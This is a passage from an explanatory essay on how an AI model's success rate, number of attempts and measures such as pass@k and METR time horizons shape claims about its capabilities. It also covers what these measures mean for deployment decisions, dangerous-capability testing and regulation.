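An example from Mandelkern helps illustrate how pass@k relates to ability. Ann has two shuffled decks of cards and can draw one card from either deck without looking. What is the chance that she can draw a club? The obvious answer is 1/4, since a quarter of the cards in each deck are clubs.

The act conditional analysis seems to allow a different answer. It says that Ann is able to draw a club if there is some available action that would get her one if she tried it. Suppose her options are to draw from the first deck or to draw from the second. The chance that at least one of these would give her a club is

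1 − (3/4)² = 7/16 ≈ 44%

A success rate of 1/4 gives a pass@2 of 7/16. But Mandelkern finds no clear reading of "Ann will be able to draw a club" with that probability. He does find a reading on which the sentence is certain to be true, because some card in the decks is a club and nothing stops her from picking it.

Mandelkern sees this as a possible problem for the analysis, though he suspects the trouble lies in how people judge conditionals. Many people also answer 1/4 when he asks for the chance that one of the decks is such that, if Ann draws from it, she will get a club. If that answer is a mistake, people make it even when the question doesn't mention ability.

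Pass@2 describes a different situation, because it involves drawing from both decks and Ann draws from only one. If the rules let her draw a card from each, it would be natural to say there is a 7/16 chance that she can draw a club. A claim about ability therefore needs to include the number of attempts among its conditions. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the Thinkingbox tasks when it had 20 attempts at each, but that doesn't mean it has a 94% chance of being able to solve one of them in a single attempt.

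A base model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so we can reasonably say that it is able to solve the problem in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 60%, it will usually solve the problem in one attempt, which it hardly ever did before.

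## How reliable must a model be for the decision at hand?

A claim about what a model can do is incomplete without a success rate. For example, "This model can do software tasks that take a person 12 hours" may be true if the model has to succeed half the time but false if it has to succeed four times in five. The rate that matters depends on how someone plans to use the claim.

### Measuring progress with time horizons

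METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

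To find out how long the tasks take, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of the successful attempts. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. We can write it as:

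P(success) = 1 ÷ [1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ]

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* describes how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a success rate of 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the formula gives 80%, and it is always shorter than *h*. The table shows METR's estimates for four models.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
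|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 32 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | probably at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min |

For Claude Opus 4.6, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the horizon to about a tenth. It can also change which model looks better. Claude Opus 4.6 has about twice the horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50%, but a shorter one at 80%.

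That reversal may be due to chance, because the estimates are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because the best models now solve most of the tasks and few of the tasks are very long. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable for now. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the capabilities METR tracks are also getting harder to measure.

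### Why 50%?

People deciding whether to use a model may want to know its 99% horizon. METR says it doesn't report one because that would take many more tasks, and the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. A few broken tasks would also distort the result. If one task in 100 were impossible because of a mistake in its instructions, even a perfect model would have an average success rate of only 99%. The same mistake would hardly affect the 50% horizon.

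Claude Opus 4.6's two published horizons give a *b* of about 0.6. Extending the curve puts its 95% horizon at about five minutes and its 99% horizon at about 20 seconds. But these figures depend heavily on the shape of the curve, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the standard shape doesn't fit well everywhere. Fithian reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models using a more flexible curve. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model's success rate should therefore change little over that range, which includes the five-minute estimate.

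METR also argues that the choice of success rate matters less for measuring progress, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar speeds. If the 80% horizon were always a tenth of the 50% horizon, the two would double equally fast. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times also affect the growth trend less than the horizons themselves. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

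So the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. The horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2.3 hours in the old version of the measure and is about 3.6 hours in the new one, although the model is the same. Equal proportional increases in the horizon may not mean equal progress. Fithian concludes that a tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

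A 50% horizon also doesn't mean the model has a 50% chance on each task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running GPT-5 again on the kind of task it always fails won't help.

### When is a model reliable enough to use?

Somebody who wants to use a model's work needs to know what a failure would cost. Suppose that a success is worth *V*, that a failure costs *L*, and that nobody checks the output. Using the model is worthwhile on average if

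*p* > *L* ÷ (*V* + *L*)

If a success saves $200 and a failure costs $100, a success rate of 34% is enough. If a failure costs $10,000, the model has to succeed more than 98% of the time. Two companies with the same estimate of a model's success rate can therefore reasonably make different decisions about whether to use it.

Checking lowers the required rate. OpenAI studied how its own researchers use agents in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a four-hour task, spends 15 minutes checking the result, and does the whole task herself if the agent failed. On average, she spends

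15 + (0.54 × 240) ≈ 145 minutes

This saves her more than an hour and a half, even though the agent fails more often than it succeeds. But if the only way to check the result is to redo the work, she saves no time.

She would also need the success rate for her own kind of task. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. An average success rate across both kinds of task would mislead anyone who mostly does one of them.

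### Small error rates over many steps

Long tasks are harder partly because they offer more chances to make a mistake. If an agent must complete 100 steps, gets each one right 99% of the time, and can't recover from an error, its chance of finishing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The calculation is the same for the golfer trying to hole 100 short putts in a row. The table assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them.

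| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks ten times as long at the same overall success rate, even though the gain in a test of single steps is only 0.9 percentage points.

Correcting errors can have the same effect. If the agent, or a program that checks its work, catches and repairs 90% of the errors, only one step in 1,000 is left with an error. The chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, although the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

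Meyerson and colleagues took this much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their system solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. They divided the puzzle into single moves and had copies of a language model vote on each one until one answer was far enough ahead. To see why voting helps, suppose that each vote is right 99% of the time, that all the wrong votes agree, and that an answer wins when it leads by three. The chance that the wrong answer wins is

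1 ÷ (1 + 99³) ≈ one in a million

Voting works only if the votes are independent. If the model gets a particular move wrong on most attempts, voting makes the mistake more likely. Real work also rarely divides into a million small questions that the model can answer separately.

METR's results suggest that errors on ordinary tasks don't simply accumulate either. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds on about 80% of tasks that take people 70 minutes. A 12-hour task is about ten times as long, so if errors came at a constant rate and any error made the model fail the task, it would succeed on only about 10% of them. On METR's curve, it succeeds on 50%. The model may be correcting many of its mistakes, or it may be suited to some tasks and not others, regardless of their length. GPT-5's results fit the second explanation, since it always solved about a third of the tasks and never solved another third.

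An agent also can't correct errors it doesn't look for. To answer many of Raghavendra and colleagues' questions about large programs, agents had to run the program and observe what it did. The best models generally ran code more often. When Claude models missed a requirement, the most common reason (46% of cases) was that they had explained the code without running it.

### Success on tests and success at work

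The success rate also depends on what counts as success. On the code-reorganizing tasks in the same study, every model would have scored between 60% and 80% if the researchers had checked only that the program still passed its tests. But they also required the agents to meet other conditions, such as removing old definitions and avoiding duplicated code, and the scores with the same simple scaffold ranged from 10% to 39%. A company that has to maintain the code for years would care about the lower figures.

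In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks make models look far more reliable than they are at real work. Naam estimates that the best models available in September 2026 would have an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

Part of this gap may come from Naam's method. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from the models' scores on another index, not from METR's measurements, and the figure is far above the three hours that METR estimated for Claude Mythos Preview. Some of the tasks at OpenAI may also have been impossible for anyone. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. But even three hours is about 15 times as long as 12 minutes, and METR expects real work to be harder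 for AI than its tests. METR's test tasks are well specified and a program can mark them, while most jobs involve other people and less clear standards. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

A model can also complete a task every time and still not do it well enough, for example if every report it writes is slightly substandard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities. A standard for employees covers the quality of the work, which Jaster calls achievement, as well as how often it gets done.

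### When one success is enough to worry about

A low success rate can matter a lot when people test whether a model could help someone cause harm. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of computer system on 1% of attempts. The model would be useless to a company that wanted a dependable security tester. But an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of getting in at least once, and can usually tell when a break-in has worked.

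Failures in such tests are less reassuring than they seem. As we saw earlier, a model that has failed 20 times in a row could still have a success rate of almost 14%. At that rate, an attacker with 20 more attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

This reasoning assumes that failed attempts cost the attacker nothing. Suppose instead that each failure has a probability *d* of alerting the defenders, who then stop the attacker for good. The chance that the attacker eventually succeeds is

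*p* ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*]

If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts and can keep trying until a failure raises the alarm, its chance of succeeding first is about 50% if one failure in 100 raises the alarm, but only 9% if one in ten does. The success rate on a single attempt therefore matters more when failures are risky or use up a lot of time or resources. Making a biological weapon may be an example, since each attempt could take weeks and use materials that are hard to get. A tester who treats one success in many attempts as proof of capability would overstate the danger in that case, unless the attacker could recognize a bad answer before acting on it.

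AI companies have used both kinds of measure in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. For its February 2025 system card on deep research, OpenAI ran the model 16 times on each of a set of hacking exercises and reported pass@12, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. A model that solves an exercise on 5.6% of runs has a pass@12 of 50%. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used an average on 42 hard software problems, with a threshold of solving half of them. The test was meant to show whether models could do AI research themselves. An average makes sense here because an automated researcher that usually fails would be less useful than one that usually succeeds. But a lab can run many attempts and keep the best, so an average may understate what the model could contribute when good results are easy to recognize.

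### Rare behavior at scale

A harmful behavior that nobody is trying to produce can still happen many times if enough people use a model. If it occurs once in 10,000 uses, we should expect it about 100 times in a million. Yet a tester who tried the model 1,000 times would have a 90% chance of never seeing it. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the tester would need to run about 30,000 trials without seeing it once.

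The average can also hide who is at risk. A model might behave badly once in 10,000 uses for everybody, or every time for the one user in 10,000 who asks a particular question. The expected number of incidents is the same, but in the second case anyone who knows the question can produce the behavior at will.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate such risks without waiting for the behavior to happen. For each test question, they estimate the probability that the model will respond in the harmful way. If the harmful response is a particular piece of text, they can calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities, even when it is far below one in a million. They then use a pattern in the largest probabilities to predict the highest probability they would find among many more questions.

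For example, suppose the worst of 100 questions has a one in 10⁶ chance of producing the harmful response, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10⁵ chance. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 5, so it has been multiplied by 5/6. If the same happens each time the number of questions grows tenfold, the worst of a million questions will have an exponent of about 2.9, or a chance of about one in 780. A user who asked that question a few hundred times would have a fair chance of seeing the harmful response, even though the original test would probably not have produced one.

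Jones and colleagues found that they could predict whether several harmful behaviors, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, would emerge over up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. But the forecasts assume that later questions resemble the test questions. An attacker searching for a question that elicits one of these behaviors may find it much sooner than forecast.

### Is reliability part of capability?

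Some testers treat capability and reliability as separate properties and report a figure for each. The best argument for this is that one can change without the other. When Raghavendra and colleagues moved GPT-5.4 from a simple scaffold to OpenAI's Codex software, its average success rate rose from 38.0% to 43.5%, but the share of tasks it solved on all three attempts rose only from 28.9% to 29.2%. A single score would have hidden this difference. Someone who can check the results and try again benefits from the higher average, while someone who needs the same task to work every time gains almost nothing.

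Others think that an unreliable model doesn't really have the capability. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, compare AI systems to aircraft, which people trust because they fly repeatedly in all kinds of weather, not because they flew once. They write that a single correct output "proves nothing" and that an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average score looks strong.

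One correct proof of a hard theorem can be strong evidence about a model, so it goes too far to say that a single success proves nothing. Whether an agent is acceptable is also a different question from whether it is capable. Harding and Sharadin's example of a program that writes random text is a better argument for including reliability in the definition of capability. If capability required no reliability, that program would be capable of almost anything.

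That argument shows that capability needs some reliability, but not that a model that succeeds 60% of the time lacks a capability that a model at 99% has. It seems best to require enough reliability to rule out flukes, given the number of attempts the user will have, and to report any reliability beyond that as a separate figure.

The disagreement matters in practice when a law or a company's policy depends on whether a model is "capable" of something. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task on 5% of runs. It falls far short of a 50% average success rate, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. The model could therefore escape strict safeguards under a policy that uses the average, but be subject to them under a policy that counts any success in 50 attempts. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk"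 to evaluate them with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, but El Filali and Bedar point out that it gives little guidance on what those methods should be. Unless regulators specify the number of attempts and the required success rate, developers will have to choose them, and their choice may determine whether the model counts as dangerous.
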